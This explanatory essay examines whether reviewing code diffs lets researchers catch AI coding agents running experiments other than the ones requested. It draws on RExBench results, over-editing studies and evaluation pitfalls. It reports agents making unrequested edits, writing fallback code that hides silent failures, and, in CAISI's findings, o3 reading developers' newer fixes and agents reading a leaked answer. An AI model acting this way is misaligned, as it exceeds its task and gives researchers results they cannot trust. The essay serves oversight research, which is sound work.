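# Whether code diffs make AI agents' deviations from intended methods easier to audit

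## What a diff shows and what counts as a deviation

A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands to complete a task described in words. Researchers now give such agents experiments to carry out, often by changing the code of an earlier study to try something new. *RExBench* (Edwards, Lee et al., 2025) is a benchmark for this kind of work, with tasks that extend 12 published papers. For each task, the agent receives the paper, its codebase and a written instruction, and returns a patch, also called a diff, which lists the lines the agent added and removed.

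A reviewer can check the agent's work by reading the diff instead of the whole program. Does that make it easier to notice that the agent ran a different experiment from the one the researcher asked for? And which deviations would even a careful reader of the diff miss?

### How a diff is made and read

The Unix program diff, which dates from 1974, compares two versions of a file line by line. According to the manual for the GNU version, *Comparing and Merging Files* (Free Software Foundation, 2023), the program looks for long runs of shared lines and reports the differing groups between them, called hunks. In the common "unified" format, a minus sign marks a line found only in the old version, a plus sign marks a line found only in the new version, and a space marks a line found in both. By default, the program prints up to three shared lines on each side of a hunk to show where the change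 is.

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to add a penalty on large parameters to the training of a model. With one line of context on each side, the diff might look like this:

```
 pred = model(batch.x)
-loss = mse(pred, batch.y)
+loss = mse(pred, batch.y) + cfg.l1_weight * l1_norm(model)
 loss.backward()
```

The first line computes the model's predictions for a batch of examples, and the last works out how to adjust the model. The lines between them change the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, from the mean squared error to the same error plus a penalty. These four lines show that the penalty exists and where it is added, but not how strong it is. Its strength depends on the value of `cfg.l1_weight`, which appears nowhere in the diff if the baseline code already defines that setting in a file the agent didn't change.

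Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) define a compact notation in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*. A codebase R is a set of files, and a patch X is a set of pairs, each containing a file and a line that the patch changes, inserts or removes in it. |X| is the number of lines the patch touches, and R∘X is the codebase after the patch is applied. For an agent's experiment, R is the baseline codebase, the research code before the agent edited it. Gloaguen and colleagues studied cases where an earlier change had already fixed the reported fault, so the right answer was the empty patch, |X| = 0. The agents they tested made unnecessary edits to the working code in 35 to 65% of cases, so a patch can easily contain lines that the task did not call for.

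A diff describes the difference between two end states, and there is usually more than one way to describe it. The Free Software Foundation gives the example of a file with the lines a, b, c and a second file with the same lines in reverse. If the diff program treats c as the shared line, it reports that a and b moved from before c to after it. If it treats b as the shared line, it reports that a and c swapped places. Both diffs are correct, but neither shows what edits the person or agent made. A function that an agent wrote, tested and then deleted does not appear in the diff. For binary files, which often hold datasets and trained models, the program normally reports only that the two versions differ.

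A trajectory records the work itself, as the sequence of what an agent read, wrote, ran and saw. *TrajMark* (2026) describes an agent as repeatedly observing the state of the repository, asking a language model for the next decision, executing a tool, and recording the action and its result. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of agents that touch files without being asked to, shows why diffs and trajectories are not interchangeable. Its designers could find created, updated and deleted files by comparing the repository before and after the run. Reading a file does not change it, so to find out which files an agent had read, they needed the execution logs and a second language model to judge them. Edwards and colleagues also collect both diffs and logs, but they ask for the logs only to confirm that an agent did the task without human help.

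### The parts of an experiment that decide its result

A machine learning result depends on many things besides the code that defines the model.

The run begins with a launch command, which starts the program and may set options such as the number of training steps. The program then reads one or more configuration files, which are text files of settings. If neither the command nor a configuration file specifies a setting, the code uses a default value or behaviour. The program combines all of these into the effective configuration, which is the only configuration that affects the result. Next the program loads the data and divides it. This data split normally has one part for training, one for choosing between versions of the model (validation) and one for the final score (test). The model code determines what the model can learn, and the loss code determines what training rewards. An evaluation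 script then turns the model's outputs into the reported score. The whole run depends on a software environment, which consists of the installed libraries in their particular versions, each with its own defaults.

Edwards and colleagues control most of this. They run every patch in a container with fixed package versions, on the same hardware configuration as their reference solution, and they fix the random seeds (the numbers that start off a program's random choices) wherever they can. A researcher who gives an agent a codebase and a terminal has no such controls unless someone builds them. Without them, the agent may choose the command, edit the configuration, install a library or decide which of several runs to report.

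Mismatches between a described method and its code turn up in all of these regions. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collects 92 real cases in which a paper and its repository do not match, and sorts them by the part of the experiment they affect: algorithm, model, loss, evaluation, data or training. Algorithm and loss mismatches were the most common, at 25% and 24% of the cases. These shares reflect what people noticed and reported, because the cases come from complaints on GitHub and published reproduction attempts. The collection also excludes mismatched defaults that the user could have corrected through a configuration file or command-line option, so it cannot show how often wrong settings spoil actual runs.

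### The intended method and its three sources

The intended method is the procedure that the researcher asked the agent to carry out. It is seldom all written in one place. For example, one *RExBench* task extends an earlier study, WinoDict, which tested whether a language model can learn an invented word from a definition in its prompt. WinoDict used sentences in which the model must work out what a pronoun refers to. The extension replaces the invented words with existing English ones to see whether overriding a known meaning is harder than learning a new word, and whether the word's frequency makes a difference.

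The instruction specifies much of the method. The agent must draw replacement nouns, verbs and adverbs from the most frequent 20% or the least frequent 20% of words, and adjectives from the top or bottom 35%; a third group has no filter. It must also inflect each replacement to match the original, put the definition at the end, give the model five worked examples per prompt, and use one particular model. The paper provides the background that the instruction assumes, such as how the original problems work and why a definition accompanies them. The instruction also tells the agent to "keep all aspects of the original repository unchanged unless explicitly specified above", which makes the baseline code part of the instruction. Every setting in R that the text does not mention therefore counts as a setting the researcher asked for.

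The third source is unwritten convention. The instruction doesn't require the three frequency groups to share the same underlying test sentences, but a researcher would assume it, because otherwise a difference in scores could come from the sentences rather than the words. Instructions also don't normally forbid choosing the best version of a model by its score on the test data, although doing so defeats the purpose of having a separate validation part.

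The less a researcher writes down, the more convention determines what counts as a deviation. Edwards and colleagues revised their instructions through several rounds, and they concede that the result is far clearer than what a human researcher usually gets, such as an adviser asking a student, "How about we try X this time?" After a request like that, two competent people could agree about what the code in a diff does and still disagree about whether it is what the adviser meant.

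The written sources can also contradict each other. *Do Papers Tell the Whole Story?* (2026), a study of bioinformatics software, examined the causes of inconsistencies in ten projects checked by hand. Some authors had released a different version of the code from the one behind the reported experiments, through an incorrect upload or poor maintenance. One paper described a filtering strategy that the researchers could not find in the released code. An agent that extends such a repository cannot follow both the code and the paper. The *RExBench* team avoided most of this problem by having an expert confirm, before writing the task, that each codebase reproduced its paper's results. Without that check, the intended method is incomplete unless the researcher specifies whether to follow the paper or the code when they conflict.

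### Deviations, bugs and permitted choices

A deviation is any difference between the intended method and the computation that produced the reported result. This definition applies to a run, whereas Baumgärtner and Gurevych define a "paper-code discrepancy" as a meaningful conflict between the method in a publication and its implementation in a repository. They exclude bugs and wrong defaults that a user can override. Excluding such defaults is reasonable when judging a repository, because anyone can set the option and run the right experiment. But a run has already used a particular value, and if that value was wrong, the reported result comes from a different experiment. The prompt in *Dude* (2026), a later system for finding such discrepancies, has a broader working definition that includes formulas, algorithms, processes and "other settings".

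Code can deviate from the intended method without containing a bug. Suppose a researcher wants a plain logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, as a point of comparison. The agent calls the `LogisticRegression` class from the Python library scikit-learn and leaves its options at their defaults. The documentation page, scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression*, warns that "regularization is applied by default": the library adds a penalty that pulls the model's coefficients towards zero, at a strength set by the default `C=1.0`. The code works as documented, but the coefficients come from a different procedure than unpenalized logistic regression. Whether this counts as a deviation again depends on convention, since some machine-learning researchers would take the penalty for granted, while a statistician who asked for a plain model would not. The diff would show the call but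 not the value of `C`.

A bug makes code do something its author did not intend. Many bugs are not deviations, such as a typo that garbles a progress message but does not affect the score, but some are. In one *RExBench* task, two of the agents misused a component of a language-processing library, which raised an error. Both had also written code to catch errors at that point and continue with the sentence structure from the original paper, so the script ran to the end without performing the new manipulation there. In a different task, an agent's code failed to read a library's output correctly and used 0.0 instead, and the final numbers were identical to those of the original study. These are silent errors, which let the code finish but make the result wrong.

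An implementation choice is permitted if the instruction, the paper and convention all leave it open. For example, the agent may edit an existing file or put the same code in a new one, and Edwards and colleagues point out that a solution made entirely of new files could score perfectly. A more specific instruction can rule out choices that would otherwise be permitted. Where Edwards and colleagues foresaw that a free choice might add random variation, they ruled it out, for instance by requiring the Pearson correlation function from the scipy library instead of a home-made one.

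Even a small change can count as a deviation under the definition. One agent in the same benchmark changed a metadata field in a settings file without being asked, and that field was part of the input in one of the experimental conditions. The change may have shifted the score a little or a lot, but either way the run no longer quite matched the instruction.

### Reviewing a change and auditing an experiment

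Reading diffs is a habit from software engineering, where reviewers use them to decide whether to merge a change. In Google's published account of code review, an engineer uploads a patch with a description, colleagues comment on the diff, and the engineer revises it until a colleague marks it "looks good to me". The main goal is to get another engineer's consent to the change, which means that the code does what its author claims and that others can understand it. Reviewers generally defer to the author's approach, and Google encourages them to approve a change that improves the codebase even if it isn't perfect. They also check correctness, but Google attaches more importance to whether the code will still make sense as the codebase grows.

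According to NASA's *Basics of Software Auditing*, auditors should measure the work against criteria both sides have agreed, preferably before the project starts, draw conclusions only from the evidence they have collected, and concentrate on records. Clinical research offers the closest parallel to an agent's experiment. Under the international guideline for clinical trials, which ACRP's *Audit* reproduces, an audit examines a trial's activities and records to determine whether the staff followed the protocol in conducting the trial and in recording, analysing and reporting the data. The protocol corresponds to an agent's intended method, but has the advantage of being written out in full beforehand. Even so, the FDA's regulations did not define a protocol deviation, so the agency proposed a definition in a 2024 draft guidance, *Protocol Deviations for Clinical Investigations of Drugs, Biological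 Products, and Devices*.

A reviewer and an auditor can reach opposite verdicts on the same four lines. A reviewer of the penalty example would check that the new term is correct and readable, and could approve it without knowing the value of `cfg.l1_weight`. An auditor needs to know the value the run used. If it was zero, the patch is still good code and may well deserve merging, but the reported score comes from a model trained without the penalty. Conversely, a reviewer would reject a clumsy script full of hard-coded paths from a shared codebase, but the script may have carried out the researcher's method exactly.

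## The argument for auditing by diff

Some researchers already arrange an agent's work so that people can audit it by diff. In *autoresearch*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026) gives an agent a small program that trains a language model and lets it experiment overnight. The agent edits the code, trains for five minutes, keeps the edit if the score improved, and tries another. It may change only `train.py`, which contains the model, the training loop and the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters). The code that prepares the data and computes the score is in `prepare.py`, which the agent must leave alone. Karpathy says he limits the agent to one file to keep "the scope manageable and diffs reviewable".

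The idea is that an auditor who trusts the old code only has to check the new lines. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The baseline codebase correctly implements everything that the new experiment should leave alone.
2. Every deviation appears in some changed line.
3. A reviewer who reads those lines can recognise the deviation.
4. Someone does read them.

### What goes wrong if a premise is false

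If the baseline codebase is wrong, the new experiment inherits the error and the diff does not show it. In Karpathy's setup, a mistake in `prepare.py` would affect all of the roughly 100 experiments an agent can run in a night, even if every diff were flawless. A researcher who only wants to know whether an edit beats the baseline may still get the right answer if the mistake affects both equally, although both scores will be wrong.

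A correct baseline doesn't guarantee that every deviation appears in a changed line, because an agent can fail to make a necessary change. One task in *RExBench*, the benchmark of research extensions, requires retraining a model without early stopping, a rule that ends training once the validation score stops improving. Suppose the baseline applied this rule in two places and the agent removed it from only one. The remaining rule would spoil the result, but it wouldn't be among the changed lines. An empty diff makes a total omission obvious, but a partial omission is easy to miss among changes that look complete. Deviations can also come from inherited defaults and data splits, or from a launch command that isn't in the codebase.

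Even when a deviation appears in a changed line, the reviewer may not recognise it. The effect of a line often depends on code elsewhere. In `train.py`, for example, the setting `DEPTH` controls the complexity of the model, and the program calculates many other variables from it. If an agent lowers `DEPTH` from 8 to 4, the diff shows that one changed line but not the formulas that use it. Reviewers can also put too much trust in the text around the code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a test of AI review agents, includes a faulty condition in the browser-automation tool Selenium that every model approved. A code comment and the description of the change both presented the intended behaviour as fact, and the models accepted this without checking.

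Agents also tend to give reviewers more to read than the task requires. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) found that many strong models fix small bugs correctly but rewrite far more code than the fix needs. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, the benchmark of unrequested actions, agents made unintended changes to function bodies in up to 59% of coding cases. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) compared patches from 18 models with developers' patches for the same tasks. The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers did, though most of the extra edits were tests and documentation.

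Goel and colleagues reverted one block of changes at a time and reran the task's tests to find out which code a patch needed. On average, 11% of the blocks in an agent's patch made no difference to the test results, compared with about 14% in the developers' patches. However, 89% of the agents' unneeded blocks still changed what the program does, for instance by suppressing an error on inputs that the tests didn't cover. Such a block could alter the score in an experiment, though it may be harmless or even useful in ordinary software. Agents that audited their own diffs found only 35.5% of the unneeded code, and about a third of what they flagged was needed.

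Finally, the argument fails if nobody reads the diff. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly use coding agents, 12 of them at a single company. When an agent edited an existing codebase, some developers reviewed its work more strictly than a colleague's. One reported, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." They were more relaxed about programs built from scratch, including research prototypes. An agent's experiment partly fits both cases, since it edits existing code but is often a quick test of an idea.

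The interviewees also took shortcuts, such as skimming the agent's summary or treating passed tests as proof that the code was correct. One complained of having to review everything again after each correction, because the agent might have changed something else. These problems get worse when there are more diffs to review. A researcher who wakes up to 100 of Karpathy's five-minute experiments may well read only the diffs that the agent kept. That could be enough to check the final model, but it would miss a good idea that the agent implemented wrongly and discarded.

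### The comparative claim and the sufficiency claim

People who favour auditing by diff could be claiming that a deviation is easier to find in an edit to existing code than in a program written from scratch, or that reading the diff is enough to find the deviations. The first claim is enough for deciding how to set up an agent's work, but anyone who believes a result based on its diff is relying on the second.

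A simple calculation shows how far apart they are. Let v be the share of deviations that appear in the code given to the reviewer, r the chance that the reviewer reads it, and q the chance that a reviewer who reads a visible deviation recognises it. Then the share of deviations caught is

v × r × q.

The diff is sufficient only if all three numbers are close to 1, since their product can't be larger than the smallest of them. An error in the baseline or an omitted change lowers v. The comparative claim requires only that the product be larger for the diff than for a program written from scratch, given the same reviewing time.

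As a hypothetical example, suppose that 70% of deviations appear in the changed lines, and that a reviewer who reads all those lines recognises 60% of the deviations in them. The reviewer then catches 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of all deviations. If the agent had written the whole program, perhaps 95% of deviations would appear in the code, but a reviewer reading thousands of lines might recognise only 20% of them, and so catch 19% of the total. The diff more than doubles the share caught, so the comparative claim holds in this example, but the sufficiency claim fails because the reviewer still misses 58% of deviations.

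Reading a diff also isn't guaranteed to catch more deviations than reading a whole program. A program written from scratch includes the data loading and evaluation script, which a diff leaves out if the agent didn't change them. If only 20% of deviations appeared in the changed lines, the diff reader in the example would catch 12% of all deviations, fewer than the person reading the whole program.

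A diff shows what the agent started from as well as what it wrote. If an agent rewrites a prompt that the experiment should have kept, the old wording appears beside the new. If the agent writes the whole program from scratch, the reviewer sees only the agent's wording and has to know or look up what it should have been.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, provide some evidence of how hard it is to audit a program without a diff. For one part of their benchmark, they took working repositories with detailed task documents and made five changes to each that contradicted the document but passed the existing tests. One change replaced a score that required an exact match with one that accepted similar meanings. Eight AI models then had to find the changes using the document and the altered repository. With direct access to both, no model scored above 0.69 out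 of 1 on any of the three measures.

Sun and colleagues didn't give the models a diff against the original repository, which would have contained little besides the five changes. Their results therefore show how hard the search is without a diff, but not how much a diff would help. In a real agent's patch, the deviations would be mixed in with the changes that the researcher requested.

No published study appears to compare auditing diffs with auditing complete programs directly. Such a study would show some reviewers a deviation in an edit and others the same deviation in a complete new program, give both groups the same time, and count how many in each group found it. The different habits that Dhanorkar and colleagues describe come closest to a comparison, but they concern how carefully developers read, not how much they find. For now, the claim that diffs are easier to audit rests mostly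 on the plausible idea that people find more when they have less to search.

### How RExBench measures success

*RExBench* provides the closest evidence on what goes wrong when agents run experiments by editing research code. Its 12 tasks cover changes to models, algorithms, data and evaluation. A domain expert (a PhD student or above) wrote a reference solution for each task and recorded its results, and at least one other team member checked the work. Edwards and colleagues kept the solutions private so that no model could have learned them from the web.

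An agent succeeds if its patch produces the right numbers. For a fully deterministic experiment, the results must equal those of the reference solution. For the others, the team ran the reference solution five times with different random seeds and calculated the mean m and standard deviation s of the results. The agent's result x then had to satisfy

m − 2s ≤ x ≤ m + 2s.

These ranges were narrow in practice, and the team observed no wrong implementation whose result fell inside its range and no correct one whose result fell outside. This makes the benchmark unusually useful for studying deviations. Most software tests check that a program behaves acceptably, but here a result outside the range shows that the agent ran a different experiment, even if its code looks fine.

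Two further measures help to locate the failures. Execution success is the share of runs that finish without an error. File recall is the share of the files edited by the expert that the agent edited too:

file recall = |F_agent ∩ F_expert| / |F_expert|,

where F_agent and F_expert are the sets of files that each of them edited.

The main experiment combined six language models with two agent frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools. In aider, the model had to propose all its edits at once. In OpenHands, it could search the codebase, read files and revise its edits over up to 250 steps. Each of the 12 resulting agents attempted every task five times, for 60 runs per agent.

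OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet did best. The table shows its results without hints beside those of three other models in the same framework. The team added Claude 4.5 Opus after the main experiment.

| Model in OpenHands | Final success | Execution success | File recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27% | 45% | 71% |
| GPT-5 | 27% | 62% | 76% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 33% | 68% | 76% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 42% | 70% | 72% |

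For Claude 4 Sonnet, 41 of the 60 runs finished, and 20 of those gave the right result. The other 21 ran a different experiment from the one in the instruction, and there was no crash to alert anyone.

The high file recall is mildly good news for a reviewer because it means the agents mostly worked where an expert would expect changes, but it is little evidence that the changes were right. In a task about training language models on artificially altered English, aider with Claude 4 Sonnet edited all the expected files and finished all five runs, but every result was wrong. On the WinoDict task about words with new meanings, OpenHands with the same model edited only a quarter of the files the expert had edited, yet it got the right result in three of five runs.

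### What the errors reveal about reading diffs

Edwards and colleagues manually reviewed the edits behind the silent errors of their two best agents, OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet and with GPT-5. Logic errors outnumbered wrong values, such as an incorrect setting or file path, by about two to one. The team rated 16 errors as easy to debug, 4 as medium and 4 as hard. Many of the medium and hard ones came from unrequested edits, including faulty error handling and changes to irrelevant prompts or options.

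Much of this supports the comparative claim. A reader of code can at least hope to spot logic errors, and most of the faults were confined to a small area. Unrequested edits to existing code appear in the diff. In one task, OpenHands with GPT-5 changed the path of an output file, so the evaluation scripts could no longer find the results. A reviewer who saw that change in the diff would have good reason to question it.

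However, the ratings measure how hard an error is to fix, not how hard it is to notice. An "easy" error needed only a small local correction. A wrong hyperparameter (a setting chosen before training) takes seconds to correct, but a reviewer must know the right value to notice it. Hints the team prepared for a separate experiment show where such knowledge may be found. One directed the agent to the repository's README for descriptions of the hyperparameters, and another supplied the number of a special token that was somewhere in the materials but hard to find. A reviewer with only the diff would lack the same information.

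Errors hidden by fallback code are even harder to detect. In the two silent errors described earlier, the agent had misused a library, so the code fell back to the original paper's sentence structure or to the value 0.0. Both fallbacks were visible in the diff, and a cautious reviewer might have wondered whether they would ever be needed. But to learn that the program was using them, the reviewer would have had to know the library well or look at what happened when the code ran.

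The strongest evidence that diffs are not sufficient is that even the experts who had written the reference solutions couldn't always trace a failure easily. They worked under far better conditions than an ordinary reviewer. They had confirmed that the baseline reproduced the original results, controlled the software and hardware, and read the edits closely. They also had a correct solution for comparison and knew from the numbers that something was wrong. A researcher trying a new idea has no reference result and may have no reason to suspect an error unless the score looks strange.

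Edwards and colleagues don't report how many of the errors a reader could see in the changed lines and how many came from changes the agent failed to make, so *RExBench* can't supply the value of v in the calculation above. Agents did succeed less often on tasks where the expert had changed more lines, while the number of files in the codebase made no significant difference. This suggests that failures are concentrated in long diffs, which also take the most effort to read.

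### Whether the results apply to newer agents

The success rates in the main experiment come from agents that used models released by 2025 and could not run Python, which the team disabled to limit running times. This is a severe handicap, because an agent that can't run its own code won't discover that a library call fails or that a file is missing. Edwards and colleagues recommend giving agents a place to test small pieces of code. The 33% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a current agent with a normal set of tools would deviate from its instructions.

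The kinds of error are likely to persist longer than the error rates. Running the code exposes crashes first, because they produce an error message. An agent would notice a silent error only if it checked the output against some expectation. With the 0.0 fallback, the final numbers were identical to the original study's, which should have made an attentive agent or researcher suspicious.

Stronger models also made more silent errors. Edwards and colleagues counted 6 for OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 24 with Claude 4 Sonnet. Their per-task results imply a smaller rise, from 11 runs to 21. Part of the increase comes from the newer model crashing less, since a run has to finish before it can be silently wrong. But the share of finished runs with a wrong result also rose, from 41% to 51%.

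Claude 4.5 Opus, which the team tested later, reached 42% final success in OpenHands without hints. With hints about where to find things, it reached 62%, but adding step-by-step guidance lowered that to 50%. The highest score in an undated copy of the Edwards and colleagues leaderboard is 33%, below all three Opus results.

The improvement did little to reduce silent errors. On 11 of the 12 tasks, 20 of Claude 4.5 Opus's 55 runs finished with a wrong result, compared with 21 of 55 for Claude 4 Sonnet. This count excludes one task whose published figures are inconsistent, because they list correct results from Claude 4.5 Opus but no finished runs. On a task that involved learning weights for the questions in an AI-graded checklist, all five Claude 4.5 Opus runs finished with a wrong result.

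## Deviations that lie outside the changed lines

An agent's new code runs inside an existing program, which determines the settings, data and model it uses. So even if the new lines are flawless, two premises of the argument for auditing by diff can be false: that the baseline is correct (premise 1) and that every deviation appears in a changed line (premise 2).

### Settings that the new code inherits

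The simplest hidden deviation is a default that the agent should have overridden. Suppose a researcher asks for a new model that recognises objects from point clouds (sets of 3D points on an object's surface), trained with ordinary cross-entropy, the standard classification loss. The agent calls the codebase's loss function, which smooths the labels by default, so the model is trained to give the right answer a probability slightly below 1. The diff shows the call to a sensibly named function but not the default that smooths the labels.

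In *Revisiting Point Cloud Shape Classification with a Simple and Effective Baseline*, Goyal, Law and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of this choice. On ModelNet40, the field's most widely used benchmark, smoothing raised the average accuracy of four established models by 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points. The best published accuracy had risen by only 4.4 points over several years, so a gain from an unnoticed default could be mistaken for a modest advance.

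A configuration file can also override the new code. Suppose the researcher wants 200 passes over the training data (epochs) instead of 50, and the agent makes this edit:

```
-parser.add_argument("--epochs", type=int, default=50)
+parser.add_argument("--epochs", type=int, default=200)
```

The program then loads an existing file whose line `epochs: 50` overrides the defaults, so training stops after 50 epochs. This is worse than a missing value because the reviewer sees the number the researcher asked for in the diff and has no reason to look further.

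Drawing on their experience at Google, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) warn in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that a mature system can have far more lines of configuration than of ordinary code, and that any line of configuration may contain a mistake. Yet researchers and engineers often treat configuration as an afterthought. Sculley and colleagues say people should be able to see how two models' configurations differ. A code diff doesn't show this, because it compares files rather than runs. Two runs of identical files can use different settings, and a changed default may not change the settings a run actually uses.

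An inherited setting can also suit the baseline but not the experiment. Sculley and colleagues call this the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything", because a new input or a different learning setting can alter the best value of everything else. A learning rate tuned for the old loss may make training with the new one less effective. But the effect isn't always large. Goyal and colleagues retuned older models for a new training procedure and found that the official settings were already close to the best.

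### Data splits and evaluation scripts

An agent that leaves the data loading unchanged also inherits what the old code used each part of the data for. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020) found a widespread problem of this kind in metric learning, which trains models to judge how similar two items are. Most papers in the field split their data into a training set and a test set, with no validation set. They reported the best test accuracy from regular checks during training, so the same data was used to select the model and to evaluate it. *Pointy* (2026), which introduces a model for point clouds, still follows this practice and openly reports "the best-observed test accuracy" from up to 100 epochs of training.

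Whether leaving the selection rule unchanged is a deviation depends on the intended method. If a researcher tells the agent to keep everything else unchanged, the agent is arguably right to keep the rule. But the resulting score is comparable only with scores selected the same way, and codebases in the same field can use different rules. Goyal and colleagues found that the code for two well-known point-cloud models, PointNet and PointNet++, tests the final model, while the code for two others, DGCNN and RSCNN, reports the best test score from any epoch. They couldn't tell from the code which rule was used for another model, so they had to assume one.

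An evaluation script can also measure something other than what its name suggests. RSCNN's script averages a model's predictions over several randomly scaled copies of each test object, repeats this 300 times, and reports the highest accuracy. Goyal and colleagues point out that this most helps models whose predictions vary most between repetitions. An agent could therefore raise a model's score by adding a component that makes its predictions less stable, without changing the script. The diff would show the component but not the 300 repetitions.

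Together, such choices can affect results more than a new model does. When Goyal and colleagues trained and evaluated PointNet++ with RSCNN's procedure instead of its own, its accuracy rose from 90.0% to 93.3%, with no change to the model.

### A worked example: the best of 20 checkpoints

Suppose an agent adds a new term to the loss in a repository of 10,000 lines. The term takes 12 lines and is correct. The agent doesn't touch the training loop, which works roughly like this:

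```
for epoch in range(20):
    train(model, train_data, loss_fn)
    acc = accuracy(model, test_data)
    if acc > best_acc:
        best_acc = acc
        save(model)
report(best_acc)
```

After each epoch, the loop tests the current version of the model, called a checkpoint, and keeps it if its test score is the highest so far. The reported accuracy is therefore the best of 20 scores, but the researcher compares it with a figure from an earlier paper, which is the single score of a final checkpoint.

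Now suppose that the new term is useless and that every checkpoint has a true accuracy of p = 85%, meaning that it would get 85% of an endless supply of similar items right. With only n = 1,000 test items, the measured score will be somewhat higher or lower by luck. The standard error, which is the typical size of this error, is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.85 × 0.15/1,000) ≈ 0.0113,

or 1.13 percentage points. The score of a checkpoint fixed in advance is right on average, because good and bad luck balance out. The highest of 20 scores is too high on average, because the loop picks whichever checkpoint was luckiest. If the scores are independent and roughly follow a normal distribution, the highest of 20 lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value. The expected inflation is therefore 1.87 × 1.13 ≈ 2.1 points, and the useless term seems to raise accuracy from 85% to about 87.1%.

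Real checkpoints give less inflation because their scores are correlated. They all face the same 1,000 items, and checkpoints from one training run have much in common, so they tend to get the same items right. If the test happens to contain many easy items, all 20 scores rise together, and picking the highest gains nothing from that shared luck. A checkpoint can stand out only through luck that the others don't share. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the expected inflation is

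2.1 × √(1 − ρ) points.

This comes to about 1.5 points for ρ = 0.5, 0.9 for ρ = 0.8 and 0.5 for ρ = 0.95. A researcher can estimate ρ by counting the items that one checkpoint gets right and another gets wrong. If two checkpoints with the same accuracy p disagree in this way on a share d of the items, then 1 − ρ = d/(2p(1 − p)). When d is 5%, ρ is about 0.8. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found the same effect among separate image classifiers, whose similar predictions keep a shared test set reliable for longer.

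Goyal and colleagues compared four point-cloud models and found that reporting the best test score instead of the final model's raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.2 points, with other choices held fixed. They trained for 1,000 epochs and tested on 2,468 objects. If the 1,000 test scores had been independent, picking the best would have inflated an accuracy of about 90% by about 2 points, so correlation between the scores seems to have removed a good part of the inflation. The measured gaps may also include some real difference in quality between the best and final checkpoints.

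In the example, a reviewer with only the diff sees 12 correct lines, or 0.12% of the repository, and can confirm that the new term matches its formula. To find the fault, the reviewer would have to ask which checkpoint produced each of the two scores and which data was used to choose that checkpoint. The diff doesn't contain this information, and the repository contains it for only one score, because the other comes from a paper. If the agent had also run the old loss through the same loop, both scores would have been too high by about the same amount and the comparison would have been roughly fair.

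### Commands, environments and cached files

Some deviations aren't in the repository. An agent may test its code on a tenth of the data by adding an option to the launch command, and later report that run's score as the final result. The command was only in the terminal, so the diff is the same as if the agent had used all the data. Edwards and colleagues partly avoid this problem in *RExBench*. Their task about words with new meanings requires a single script that runs the whole experiment without command-line options, so the options are in a file that the diff includes.

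The same task also depends on a language model stored outside the repository. The instruction gives the model's location and warns that the agent may not be able to see it from the repository. A diff can show that location but not which model is stored there. If someone replaced the model with another version, the same code would run a different experiment. The same is true of installed libraries, whose defaults can change between versions.

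Cached files can keep a correct edit from taking effect. Suppose an agent changes a data-preparation function to remove duplicate examples, as the researcher asked. Code that the agent didn't change first checks for a saved copy of the prepared data, finds one from last week, and never calls the function. The diff shows working code for removing duplicates, but the model trains on data that still contains them.

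Sculley and colleagues explain that such dependencies are easy to miss because compilers and similar tools can trace which pieces of code rely on each other, but far fewer tools do this for data. Data from another system can also change at any time. If a model has learned to compensate for a badly calibrated input, silently correcting that input will make its predictions worse. A repeated experiment could then give a different result even though the code diff is empty.

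### Edits that the agent never made

Most requests are for something new, which a reviewer can look for in the added lines. Others require removing existing behaviour, as in the *RExBench* task of retraining a model without early stopping. The reviewer then has to check that the behaviour no longer occurs anywhere in the program, including in code the diff doesn't show.

Early stopping can also affect which checkpoint is tested, because the program may load the one with the best validation score after training ends. Suppose the agent removes the rule that stops training early but leaves the loading step alone. Training now runs to the end, which can be checked in the log, but the program may still test the same early checkpoint as before.

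The correct diff for such a task can be very small, so it is hard to tell from a diff's size whether it is complete. The expert's solution to the early-stopping task raised the code's cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through a program) by only 3, compared with 93 for the task with the largest increase.

### Information that the agent should not have used

An experiment can also go wrong because of something the agent read. CAISI, the AI testing centre of the US standards institute NIST, described several such cases in 2025. One involved Cybench, a set of security puzzles in which an agent must find a secret string by breaking into a program or investigating files. CAISI discovered that one task's configuration file accidentally contained the string and that agents had found it there. Their answer was correct, but it was not evidence that they could solve the puzzle.

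CAISI found other cases by searching the agents' transcripts with a language model and checking the results by hand. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, OpenAI's o3 sometimes downloaded a newer version of the library it was meant to repair and read how the developers had fixed the bug. The resulting patch can be good, and another agent might have written the same lines without help, so a reviewer could not tell the two cases apart from the diff alone.

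In a research project, an agent might open the test file to check its format, notice what the questions are like, and write a prompt that suits them. The prompt appears in the diff and looks sensible. But the test score no longer measures how well the method works on unseen questions, and only the trajectory records that the agent opened the file.

CAISI describes successful cheating as relatively rare on most of its benchmarks. It found two cases of o3 using newer code in this way among 498 tasks, and none for the four other models it checked, but it warns that its search may have missed some.

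### Drift over many acceptable diffs

A deviation can also build up over a series of changes. Suppose an agent runs ten successive experiments and in each discards the 1% of training examples that look least reliable. A reviewer might accept each removal. By the end, the agent has removed almost 10% of the data, probably including many of the hardest examples, but the tenth diff shows only the last 1%. Karpathy's overnight experiments accumulate changes this way, since each edit the agent keeps becomes part of the baseline for the next.

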